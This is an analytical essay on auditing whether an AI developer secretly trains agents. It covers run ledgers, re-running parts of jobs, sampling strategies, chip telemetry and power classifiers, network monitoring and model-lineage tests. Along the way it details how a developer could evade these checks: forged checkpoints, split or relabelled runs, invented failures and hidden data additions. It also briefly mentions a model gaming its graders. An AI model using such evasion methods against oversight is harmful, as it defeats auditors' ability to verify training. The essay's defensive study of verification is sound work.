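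Developers should already have much of this information. Erben and colleagues expect a company to have finished its preliminary experiments by the time it starts a large training run, and suggest that it could use material from its ablations to support the compute estimate it sends to the European Commission. But it would be unreasonable to make researchers fill in seven fields by hand for every job, when about 1,500 of Moshi's runs took less than one GPU-day each. The software that launches a job could probably fill in every field except the question.

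Storage should not be a serious obstacle either, at least for text. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a language model's inputs and outputs for a month costs on the order of 0.01 per cent as much as processing them. Their estimate is for user data, but rollouts are also model-written text, and storing them for a year would still cost well under 1 per cent as much as processing them. Copies of environments and checkpoints take up more space.

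For each failed run, the list also needs to give the reason it stopped and its last usable checkpoint. Otherwise, a developer could easily invent failed runs. Moshi's failed runs used about 326,000 GPU-hours, more than M1's reinforcement learning used. But most of them were small, so hiding a run the size of M1's among them would take about 1,200 invented failures of average size, or a few large enough to attract attention.

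### Repeating part of a job

If the developer has saved the files, the auditor can test an entry by repeating part of the job. Suppose a run's checkpoints divide it into 100 segments. The auditor picks three at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint, allowing for measurement error. This takes about 3 per cent of the original compute. To protect the developer's secrets, Scher and Thiergart would run this check in a data centre that both sides trust and report only whether the job matched its description.

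A match shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the developer produced the checkpoints that way. Baker and colleagues describe several possible forgeries. A developer could join pieces of different runs and present them as one. If only one of the 100 segments contains a join, three random checks have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, so tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment work better. A developer could also write "training" code that copies finished weights out of a data file. To guard against such forgeries, the auditor can require verifiably random starting weights and data order, and can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it most recently trained on. Few experiments have tested how well these defences work.

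Suppose a developer trained an agent but recorded the job as question answering. If it hands over the real code and rollouts, the re-run will match, but the auditor will find terminal commands in the rollouts. If it hands over fake versions, it needs checkpoints that question-answering code could have produced, and the surest way to get them is to run the question-answering job as well. That takes chip-hours, which the developer would have to hide somewhere else. Compute accounting is therefore more useful combined with re-running than alone, because it limits how much compute a developer can use for forgery.

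Agentic runs are particularly hard to repeat. A model chooses its words partly at random, and the auditor can reproduce those choices from a saved random seed. But chips also round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them, and in some models the path an input takes depends on which other inputs the chip is processing at the same time. A tiny difference can change one word in a command, which changes the starting point of every later step. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same, a forty-step rollout would match the original 67 per cent of the time, and all eight rollouts in a group would match only 4 per cent of the time.

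Baker and colleagues believe that exact repetition is feasible for a model whose weights are fixed, for example by using whole-number arithmetic, which has no rounding errors of this kind. But in reinforcement learning the weights keep changing, so an error in one update affects every later rollout. The auditor also cannot insist on a random data order, because the model generates its data during training and there is no fixed set to shuffle.

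Live tools add further differences between a run and its rerun. Websites change, software packages get updates, and a command that finished just within its time limit in March may exceed it in June. In a simulated customer-service task, another model may play the customer, and its replies may differ. Even an honest developer might be unable to reproduce such a run from its code and settings.

The developer could instead save everything the tools returned. The auditor could then repeat the weight updates on the saved rollouts, restart a few environments from stored copies to see whether they give the recorded rewards, and calculate how probable each saved command was under the checkpoint that supposedly wrote it. None of these checks requires the original websites. If the saved rollouts are full of terminal commands, the auditor can skip the checks, since the developer has already broken the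 promise.

A developer can also free chip-hours by claiming to have repeated a job more often than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest countering this by looking for near-duplicates and requiring them to be rare. That rule does not suit research, because ablations are near-duplicates by design and *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes running every setting three times. In an experiment of that size, a developer that logged three runs of each setting but did only one would free about 21,000 H100-hours, enough for five of the agentic coding runs mentioned above. A better rule would require separate saved checkpoints for each repetition, which should differ because the random seeds differ.

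### Choosing by size or at random

An auditor cannot investigate every job this closely, so what the audit can find depends largely on which jobs the auditor chooses. Moshi's 3,534 runs illustrate the difficulty, although none of its known training phases was reinforcement learning.

Checking every run that took more than one GPU-month (730 GPU-hours) would make it hard to hide a long run, but it would miss every fine-tuning run, since those were influential but small. About 460 runs, or 13 per cent, were above this cut-off, and together they used 89 per cent of the compute in the parts of the project with detailed logs. The same cut-off would catch an agentic coding run of 4,096 GPU-hours and only just catch the *DEEPRUBRIC* research agent, at 750. It would miss the agent in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, which took about 288.

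The auditor could instead give every run the same chance of selection. Let p be that chance, and let d be the chance that the auditor recognises an undeclared agentic run after opening its entry. The auditor catches any particular agentic run with probability pd and misses it with probability 1 − pd. If there are m such runs, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)ᵐ

If p is 0.1, the auditor opens about 353 of the 3,534 entries. When ten of the 3,534 are agentic runs, the chance of catching at least one is 65 per cent if the auditor recognises every agentic run they open, and 40 per cent if they recognise half. With only one agentic run, the chances are 10 and 5 per cent. Random sampling is therefore much better at exposing a regular practice than a single run. Since the chance depends on p multiplied by d, improving the entries until the auditor recognises every agentic run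 instead of half raises it as much as doubling the number of checks.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so that an auditor who misses one is no more likely to miss the next. This is optimistic, because ten runs from the same project probably share code, environments and a cover story. If the auditor is equally likely to recognise all of them or none, the chance of detection falls from 40 to 33 per cent.

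The developer must also be unable to change an entry after learning that the auditor has chosen it. One solution is for the developer to send the auditor a fingerprint of every entry at regular intervals. The auditor picks some of the fingerprints, and the developer reveals only the corresponding entries, which must still match them. Baker and colleagues propose blind sampling of this kind for stored user data. Applied to a run ledger, it would let the developer keep 90 per cent of its research private without letting it predict which 10 per cent the auditor will read.

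Some developers might try to stay below a size limit by splitting a long run into short jobs. Heim and colleagues compare this to the way money launderers divide a large payment into small ones to avoid a bank's automatic reports. Splitting is a poor defence against random sampling. A run of M1's size would have to be split into 354 jobs to keep each below a GPU-month. Even if the auditor opened 1 per cent of all entries and recognised half of the agentic ones, the formula gives an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance would be lower if the jobs shared a convincing disguise. Each job would also have to start from the previous one's checkpoint, so the starting-checkpoint field would reveal the chain.

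Checking runs is harder at a frontier company because it uses far more compute. At $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's research spending in 2024 would buy almost 700 times as many GPU-hours as the whole Moshi project used. If OpenAI's runs were the same sizes as Kyutai's, it would have about 2.4 million of them, and 1,000 random checks would have a 0.2 per cent chance of catching one of ten agentic runs, again assuming the auditor recognises half of the agentic runs it checks. If OpenAI instead had the same number of runs as Kyutai, each 700 times larger, checking the largest 13 per cent would mean a cut-off of about 500,000 GPU-hours, and a run of M1's size would fall well below it. OpenAI's actual runs are probably somewhere between these two cases, where both methods are weaker than at Kyutai. The premise that auditors cannot see inside research compute is therefore false for a small developer that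 opens its ledger, but at the largest companies auditors would leave most entries unread even if they were allowed to read them all.

### Choosing by risk

An auditor with limited time should focus on entries more likely to describe agentic training. Warning signs include sandboxes or web access during the run, a reward for completing a task, a capable starting checkpoint, and far more compute than the team planned. These signs are more relevant to the tool-only promise than a run's size is, but the developer fills in most of the fields they come from.

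To see the trade-off, suppose that 300 of 3,534 runs show such signs and that ten runs are undeclared agentic training. The auditor has time for about 350 checks and recognises half of the agentic runs they open. The table gives the chance of catching at least one of the ten.

| How the auditor divides the checks | Eight of the ten agentic runs show warning signs | None of the ten does |
|---|---|---|
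| 350 at random from all runs | 40% | 40% |
| All 300 with warning signs, 50 others | Over 99% | 7% |
| 175 with warning signs, 175 others | 94% | 24% |

Checking every suspicious entry works extremely well against drift, because a team that is not hiding anything will usually record its sandboxes, but it works badly against a developer that knows the warning signs and removes them. Dividing the checks evenly between suspicious entries and a random sample only slightly reduces the chance of detecting drift, and it triples the chance of detecting concealment by such a developer. A purely random sample does better still against that developer, so the right balance depends on whether the auditor is more worried about drift or deliberate concealment. The auditor can also check a few of the largest runs whatever their labels, since a random sample is likely to miss a single long run.

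The first suspicious entry in a run ledger need not prove anything by itself. Baker and colleagues recommend that an auditor with an ambiguous finding first ask for an explanation, then investigate the surrounding activity more closely, and only later demand more intrusive access or a pause. The auditor would naturally look next at every job that used the same starting checkpoint, code or environments. Ten related runs may each be harder to notice at first, but once the auditor finds one, these shared inputs lead to the others.

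## What hardware and network measurements reveal about an experiment

Most of the warning signs in a run ledger come from fields that the developer fills in. Chip measurements could supply warning signs that the developer doesn't control, because a chip's power draw, memory use and network traffic depend on the computation it performs, however the developer labels the job. These measurements are relevant to the third premise of the concealment argument, that an agentic run looks like legitimate research while it is running. Whether that premise holds depends largely on which kind of research the developer claims to be doing.

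### The physical pattern of reinforcement learning

During pretraining, the chips repeatedly process a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change, exchange the results and update the weights. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this cycle repeats about once a second and has a high-power computing phase and a low-power communication phase. A pretraining ablation should show a similar power pattern.

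A cycle of reinforcement learning can take many minutes, and its stages use the chips differently. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes these stages for systems at Nvidia. Memory speed can limit how fast the chips generate rollouts. After scoring, the chips process many complete rollouts in parallel to recalculate each token's probability and compute the weight changes, which uses more of their arithmetic capacity. Finally, the new weights go to the software that will generate the next batch.

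Generating rollouts is the same operation as answering users, and it takes up much of the reinforcement learning cycle. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured it at 49 per cent of the time for a 32-billion-parameter model, and 58 per cent when the responses were longer. *ROSE* (2026) reports more than 70 per cent for agentic training, and describes a system that generates rollouts on chips that also serve users.

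Agentic rollouts also vary in length. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) reports a tenfold difference between attempts at the same task by the same model. Chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest rollout, which is one reason the systems measured in *TIDE* (2026) reached only 57 to 83 per cent of their best possible throughput.

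Reinforcement learning can look different to an observer depending on how the chips are arranged. Generation and training can take turns on the same chips, and *CTRL* (2026) describes a system that runs both on them at once. They can also use separate groups of chips that work in sequence or continuously, in which case the generating chips never update weights.

| Job | Generates text | Updates weights | Delivers new weights to generating chips | Waits for outside programs |
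|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic reinforcement learning | Much of the time | After each batch of rollouts | Repeatedly | Often |
| Reinforcement learning on written questions | Much of the time | After each batch of rollouts | Repeatedly | Sometimes, for grading |
| Pretraining ablation | Only in occasional tests | Continuously | No | Rarely |
| Evaluation of an agent | Throughout | No | No | Often |
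| Synthetic-data generation | Throughout | No | No | Sometimes |

An evaluation can look exactly like the rollout stage of agentic training, including the use of sandboxes, but training also updates the model and delivers new weights. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an evaluation has to load it once. A training run with 140 updates, the number that the *DEEPRUBRIC* agent needed, would deliver about 9 terabytes to each copy of the model if it sent the full weights after every update. The amount of data transferred is not conclusive evidence, because an honest evaluation may test a long series of checkpoints, and some training methods change only a small set of added weights.

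### Reading the chips' own counters

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well software can recognise training from counters that Nvidia chips already provide. They read nine counters once a second: chip utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. None of the counters shows the model's weights, data or code, so a developer could share the readings without revealing much about its research.

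The tests covered nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to Nvidia's B200, on machines with up to eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to patterns in short stretches of the readings.

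Using 30-second stretches of measurements, the classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2 per cent of the time. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of everything else. On chip models that were new to it, the classifier was at least 99 per cent accurate for undisguised jobs. When jobs were deliberately disguised in ways that were new to it, the detection rate was usually high but fell to 43 per cent in the hardest case.

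If violations are rare, a false-alarm rate of 3.1 per cent can make most alarms false. Suppose 1,000 jobs are labelled "evaluation" and ten of them are really training. With one reading per job, the classifier would flag about ten training jobs and about 30 real evaluations, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. Taking more readings would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help if the classifier consistently misclassified one kind of evaluation as training.

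Agentic evaluations could be mistaken for training. An agent must read each tool's output before writing its next command, and in the tests in *ROSE*, tokens the model read made up 77 to 86 per cent of the total. A model processes many tokens at once when it reads, so reading resembles training more than writing does in how it uses the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari compared 286 configurations of non-training work by how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. Of these, 101 fell within the range for training, and reading prompts came especially close. The two researchers designed their classifier to use patterns over time for this reason, but they did not report testing it on agentic evaluations.

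None of the 867 training runs used reinforcement learning either. They consisted of 180 ordinary supervised runs, 224 runs that spread training across several chips in two ways, 42 runs of LoRA (a method that trains a small set of added weights) and 421 disguised runs. The 98.2 per cent figure is therefore not a detection rate for reinforcement learning, agentic or otherwise.

The classifier might do well on chips that only perform the updates, since that work resembles the fine-tuning it was trained on. On chips that only generate rollouts, it should correctly report inference. If the two stages share chips, the result depends on when the auditor takes readings. The shorter of two rollout times that *ROSE* reports is 435 seconds, long enough for fourteen consecutive readings without a weight update. An auditor would therefore have to monitor every chip in the job for at least one full cycle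 of rollouts and updates.

The developer's software reads the counters and could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on hardware that prevents this, a signed channel to the auditor, and a way to check the monitoring software. The secure processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could provide such protection, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider framework behind it as still in an early design stage.

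### Measuring from outside the chip

An auditor could attach a sensor that the developer doesn't control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI job. Their classifier distinguished between training, inference and other computation with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The weight update was the clearest sign of training.

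Every training recording contained at least one complete update. That was reasonable for the three kinds of fine-tuning in the study, but a random five seconds of reinforcement learning would often contain no complete update. The probe also requires physical access to the chip, and probably inspectors on site.

Both of these classifiers learned to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes an approach better suited to a labelled ledger. Kimpson recorded the current that a chip drew during its operator's declared work, and built a detector that raises an alarm when later work looks different. The detector needs no examples of forbidden work.

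In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. When he ran it continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes he had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The model had only 168 million parameters, and none of the training was reinforcement learning.

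An alarm from this detector means that the chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. The detector raised alarms almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them, and so trained no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

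The method suits a data centre that does the same few things every day better than it suits a research cluster. The auditor has to record every declared kind of work, under conditions that prevent the operator from adding anything else. When Kimpson left the reading of prompts out of the reference recordings, the detector flagged all of it. In a smaller check, the detector used a reference from a single day and flagged 29 per cent of the same work on other days. Researchers who start new kinds of experiment every week would constantly need new recordings, or they would keep setting off alarms.

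Measurements further from the chip are easier to install but less specific. Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for the regular rhythm of training in simulated traces of a whole data centre's power draw. Reinforcement learning with rollouts of uneven length may not produce such a rhythm. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation is possible given a power trace, which helps with compute accounting but not with identifying the type of work.

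### Training split between jobs or providers

A developer may split a run into several jobs, using chips from one company or several companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect this. They propose a procedure and consider how a customer might try to evade it, but report no experiment.

Their procedure first classifies each job roughly. Any job the customer declares as training counts as training. For the rest, the provider estimates the total number of operations, the computation speed and the rate at which the machines exchange data. A job above the threshold on all three measures is "training", one above it on only some is "potentially training", and one below it on all three is "non-training". The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs that ran one after another, or that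 ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. If their combined number of operations or speed is high enough, someone inspects them.

Seferis and Fist avoid the difficulty of exact classification by accepting many false alarms. They argue that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the operations and communication that training needs. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, and that these providers can measure the jobs, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Finally, they assume that a developer wants its model within a reasonable time, which they take to be about 18 months.

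They identified one case in which the method would fail, when the parts of a run hardly need to communicate. They considered this unlikely at frontier scale, but it has since become a more serious concern. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the machines that trained the INTELLECT-1 model over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that newer methods could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware.

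A bigger problem for the tool-only promise is that Seferis and Fist designed the procedure to find very large training runs. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations for a single job and use 10²⁶ as an example for the combined total. MiniMax's reinforcement learning run for M1 was below both. A frontier developer's declared pretraining would exceed the combined threshold anyway, so the auditor would learn nothing new from a flag on that developer.

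Grouping jobs that exchange data is still useful, because developers have ordinary reasons to split reinforcement learning into separate jobs. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a system that updates the weights on one cluster and generates rollouts on cheaper machines that the cloud company can reclaim at any time. After each update, every generating machine fetches the latest weights. If a ledger listed the two jobs as "fine-tuning" and "data generation", that traffic would show that they belonged together.

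However, one of Seferis and Fist's warning signs would need to change. They treat a training run that exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious, because training runs should not normally do this. An agent that practises on live websites during training does it constantly, including in research that the developer has declared.

### What network monitoring could add

Network traffic could provide better evidence of the link between generation and training than power draw. Baker and colleagues describe taps that copy random samples of the data going into and out of AI chips. An auditor's software would compare these samples with the code the developer had declared. Taps close to the chips reveal the most, while those between servers or at the edge of the data centre are less intrusive but reveal less of the computation.

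*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device at the edge of the data centre that would record a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves. The auditor could spot-check these fingerprints like those of ledger entries, except that a computer in a secure facility would check the matching data without showing it to the auditor.

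This would capture an agent's visits to outside websites, but not its work in sandboxes inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues say their device makes it hard to take out the results of undeclared work, but does not directly prevent the work itself. Taps on the internal network, where new weights travel between groups of chips, would be more relevant to an undeclared run. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe those taps in later work.

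Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the network instead of monitoring it. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but a very slow link to the outside. At 10 megabytes a second, that link could still carry far more text than the chips are likely to generate, but one 64-gigabyte copy of new weights would take nearly two hours to arrive. That delay would make it impractical to use a job labelled "evaluation" to generate rollouts for a larger training run.

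The restriction would not stop a run that fits inside the group. The agentic coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* took 4,096 GPU-hours, equivalent to 32 hours on 128 chips of the same kind. Smaller groups would make such runs harder, but would also hinder large models and honest experiments.

These network tools are less developed than the power measurements. Cankaya and colleagues published a specification, not a working device, and estimated that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Scher and Thiergart thought bandwidth limits would need only minor changes to existing technology. By late November 2026, power and telemetry classifiers had worked on real hardware, but only on single chips or small machines. None of the studies described here had tested one on reinforcement learning.

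### Two runs with the same operations

The third premise is weakest when the developer labels a run as the wrong kind of job. Repeated weight updates would contradict the label "evaluation" or "synthetic-data generation", and long periods of text generation would contradict "pretraining ablation". The label "reinforcement learning ablation" is much harder to contradict, because it correctly describes the operations of an agentic run.

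A run that trains a model to write 20,000-token solutions to programming problems and a run that trains it on forty-step terminal sessions of the same total length both generate text, run tests, update the weights and deliver the new ones. The terminal sessions probably involve more reading and more pauses, but the first run also has to wait while its grader runs the submitted programs. A classifier could perhaps learn to tell the two runs apart, but no study here has tested this.

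Even a perfect classifier of that kind would not be enough if the promise allowed some agentic research. An approved study and an unapproved one could run the same code on the same tasks, so their measurements would match. The studies would differ only in whether they were approved and how the model was later used.

The auditor still needs the environments, reward code and saved rollouts behind the ledger entry to establish whether a run was agentic. The rollouts show how long the tasks were, including how many actions the model took and whether each depended on the result of the last. Memory use on the host computers may also provide a lead, because *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that the host's memory, not the AI chips, limits environment setup.

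These records are much more sensitive than power readings. Heim and colleagues expected that cloud companies could identify broad types of work from information they already had, but said that checking details such as the training data would require access to the customer's code and data. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a round-up of papers involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a possible compromise in which automated systems review training code and pass a case to a person only when necessary.

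Measurements could still make that review much smaller. If they reliably identified reinforcement learning jobs, the auditor could concentrate on those. The developer could not then avoid attention by relabelling a run, as it could if the auditor relied on warning signs in the ledger. But this approach needs a classifier that recognises reinforcement learning, and it would save little work at a company where most research jobs are reinforcement learning.

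## Tracing what becomes of experimental and failed models

If measurements taken during a run cannot show whether it was legitimate, the auditor can look at what the developer does with the model afterwards. The fourth premise of the concealment argument is that the developer can use a model from a misclassified run, or data from that model, without anyone tracing it back to the run. Whether this is true depends on the records the developer keeps, and on whether the product uses the model's weights, text it generated, or only the researchers' conclusions.

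### A rule for promoting experiments

Nobody can be sure at the start of a run what will become of its weights, so it makes sense to treat the label "experiment" as provisional. A developer could label a run an experiment only while its weights and outputs stay out of every deployed model and every model that undergoes further training. Reusing either in such a model would end the run's status as an experiment, and the developer would have to declare the run's method, data and environments to the auditor first.

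Under this rule, a team that builds a product on an ablation's checkpoint has to declare the ablation. Engineers who resume a failed run have to declare that run, and a company that trains a released model on a discarded prototype's worked answers has to declare the prototype. The rule also covers a two-day test that a colleague extends for a month, because the extension trains the same weights further. The two researchers who deleted their models don't have to declare them under this rule. They still trained agents, though, and the rule only determines how the company records their runs, not whether the promise allowed them.

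Researchers often start one experiment from another's checkpoint, and requiring a written declaration each time would be unreasonable. The software that launches jobs could label most of these runs automatically. Any run that starts from a checkpoint labelled "agentic", or trains on that checkpoint's outputs, would inherit the label. A person would need to write a declaration only when labelled weights or data were about to enter a product or a model in regular use.

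A developer that is hiding an agent will not declare its promotion, so the auditor also needs records that would expose the reuse.

### Logs, snapshots and transcripts

The simplest such record is a signed log of saved checkpoints. Each entry contains the fingerprints of a checkpoint and of the previous entry, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) applies this kind of log to every action and weight update in small reinforcement learning experiments. It warns that an intact chain does not prove that the claimed training produced the record. If a developer enters a false purpose when the log begins, the chain will still be intact.

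*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed collecting evidence from the chips. At random moments, built-in software would copy the part of the model's weights held in a chip's memory. The developer would store the copy, and the chip would keep a fingerprint of it for an inspector to find. The developer would then have to produce a training transcript, meaning the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints that led to those weights.

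The smaller the run, the more chips an auditor has to inspect. In his examples, Shavit assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip that works on a run for t days has a 1 − e^(−0.1t) chance of holding at least one. MiniMax's reinforcement learning run for M1 used 512 chips for 21 days, which would leave evidence on about 450 of them. If the developer owned 100,000 chips, the auditor would have to inspect about 510 at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding one of the 450. That is manageable, since Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. But the agentic coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* used 256 chips for only 16 hours. It would leave evidence on about 17 chips, and the auditor would have to inspect about 14,000 for the same chance of finding one.

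The developer would also need a transcript for every run an inspector might find, however small, because the inspector cannot tell the size of a run from a fragment of its weights.

Shavit based the transcripts on proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle who had trained a model. It involves repeating the training between saved checkpoints, like the partial re-runs in a ledger audit. Jia and colleagues counted a proof as dishonest if it took less computation to produce than the original. Other researchers soon found ways to forge proofs, for example by choosing convenient starting weights, or by inventing or reordering data to push the weights towards a chosen result. An auditor of the tool-only promise faces a stronger opponent than Jia and colleagues had in mind, because the developer knows the true history of its model and may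 be willing to use more computation on a forgery than it used on the training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested several defences on GPT-2, a small language model, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). To stop developers from choosing convenient starting weights or data orders, they derived both from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, so that changing a single example would change both. They also developed the test that Baker and colleagues later recommended, which checks whether a checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data. The test takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

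These checks catch listed data that was never used more reliably than they catch data left off the transcript. An auditor can test whether a model remembers the listed examples, but cannot run that test on examples the developer left out. When Choi and colleagues secretly added a little computer code to the data for one stretch of training, the weights moved noticeably further than usual, and repeating that stretch confirmed the discrepancy. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few stretches would escape notice, and that the developer might mask a larger one by temporarily lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Their protocol also excludes reinforcement learning, which has no fixed dataset to order beforehand.

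### Continuous records and exact replay

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes these records more complete by logging every weight update in a signed chain. Fingerprinting a large model in full thousands of times would be slow, so the software condenses the weights first and fingerprints the result. It also replays a random selection of updates. A hidden change either alters the fingerprint or must change so many weights that a replay is likely to expose it. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The practical version relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised part of the recording software, which seems optimistic for a large AI company.

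If a training record were continuous from the random starting weights to the released model, a developer could not easily substitute an experiment's checkpoint partway through.

Exact replay has improved too. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that all 2,100 fine-tuning steps it tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, were bit-for-bit identical when repeated. Making them repeatable meant that training steps took roughly 9 to 13 per cent longer. *OVIG* (2026) instead allows for slight differences between honest runs on different hardware when comparing checkpoints. ReplayAudit's published runs used a fixed set of examples, so they avoided the main difficulties of repeating an agentic run.

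*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that it ran a computation without revealing the data. The developer would publish fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and the result. Liu and Sharma think such proofs are usually too slow for training. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

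### Testing whether one model derives from another

If the records are missing or doubtful, an auditor can compare the finished models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, calculate how likely two models would be to match so closely if they had started from separate random weights. Among 210 pairs of 21 public models, they identified all 69 related pairs. One related model had trained on another 750 billion tokens after its developers copied the parent. Reordering a network's internal units can defeat the simplest of these tests without affecting the model's answers, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version that still works after such changes.

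Other tests need only a model's outputs. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues tried one such test, by Nikolic and colleagues, on 176 language models. The test missed 14 of 160 derived models and wrongly flagged 1 of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The results could be worse if a developer tried to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), another output-based test, explicitly assumes that the provider has not adapted its model to evade it.

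Low error rates are not much help here, because the tests detect whether two models are related, while the auditor needs to know whether a product was derived from an experiment. A company's products and experiments often start from the same pretrained checkpoint, so they would test as related even if no experiment had ever contributed to a product.

Li and colleagues compare the directions in which training moved the weights, using a third model from the same family as a reference point. Given a parent and its child, their method identified the parent 95.3 per cent of the time. It was less accurate at distinguishing parent-child pairs from siblings, averaging 82.4 per cent over the two kinds of pair. If errors were equally common in both kinds, comparing one product with 100 experimental models that were not its parent would produce about 18 false alarms.

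An auditor who has the pretrained checkpoint can make a simpler comparison. Let u be the change that the experiment made to the pretrained weights, and v the change made by later training that turned the experiment into a product. If u and v are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between the experiment's change and the product's total change is

cos(u, u + v) = |u| ÷ √(|u|² + |v|²)

A cosine near 1 means the changes point the same way, and one near 0 means they are unrelated. The formula gives 0.71 if the later training moved the weights as far as the experiment did, and 0.10 if it moved them ten times as far. Models trained separately from one parent should score near 0, and Li and colleagues measured an average of 0.023 for such models. A long period of further training could therefore hide the trace of an experiment. Two ablations that share most of their data might also look like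 parent and child, because training moved their weights in similar directions. Li and colleagues' method has similar weaknesses, and they have not tested it against deliberate tampering.

These comparisons work only if the auditor has the right models to compare. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, reconstructed small family trees from the probabilities that models assigned to known examples. They identified the correct parent 74 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 17 per cent for guessing. But they assumed that no model was missing from the tree, whereas an auditor investigating concealment is looking for a missing model. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) can limit the chance of overlooking a true ancestor, but only among the candidates it is given. Both methods therefore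 depend on someone keeping the experimental checkpoints.

### Evidence that a run failed

A developer may say that a run failed because of a fault, a bad setting or a poor result. A fault should leave error messages and restart records, and an agentic run leaves many other records as well. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team that checked its reinforcement learning run every one to three days for faults and for signs that the model was gaming its graders. Each check covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments. The team extracted every tool result, reward and error, along with the reason each session ended, and counted the sessions lost to crashes. Records this detailed would take a lot of work to fake, and they would also show that the run was agentic.

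A crash proves only that the job stopped, however. The checkpoint from an hour earlier may be perfectly good.

If the developer blames a bad setting for a failed run, the auditor can look at the loss curve, which plots the model's errors during training, or at the average reward in reinforcement learning. A sudden collapse in performance supports the developer's account. The curve could be faked, but the auditor can recalculate a few points from saved checkpoints. Since a model can learn a great deal before it collapses, the auditor should test the best checkpoint as well as the last one.

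The claim that a run was abandoned because of poor results is the hardest to assess, because it depends on what the team wanted. Suppose a company hoped that an agent would complete 60 per cent of a set of coding tasks and abandoned it at 40 per cent. The company considered the run a failure, but the run still produced an agent. The auditor could give the abandoned checkpoint a terminal, set it the same kind of task, and compare its performance with that of the checkpoint from which the run began. A large improvement would show that the run had trained a working agent. The auditor should also check that the file matches a fingerprint logged during the run, because the developer might hand over a deliberately damaged copy.

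### Keeping discarded checkpoints

An auditor would want the developer to keep discarded checkpoints so that the auditor could test claims of failure and compare the checkpoints with later products. Keeping only the final weights of each run is fairly cheap. If each of the 1,472 failed runs in the Moshi project had left a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up about 21 terabytes. Storing them would cost about $400 a month at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month.

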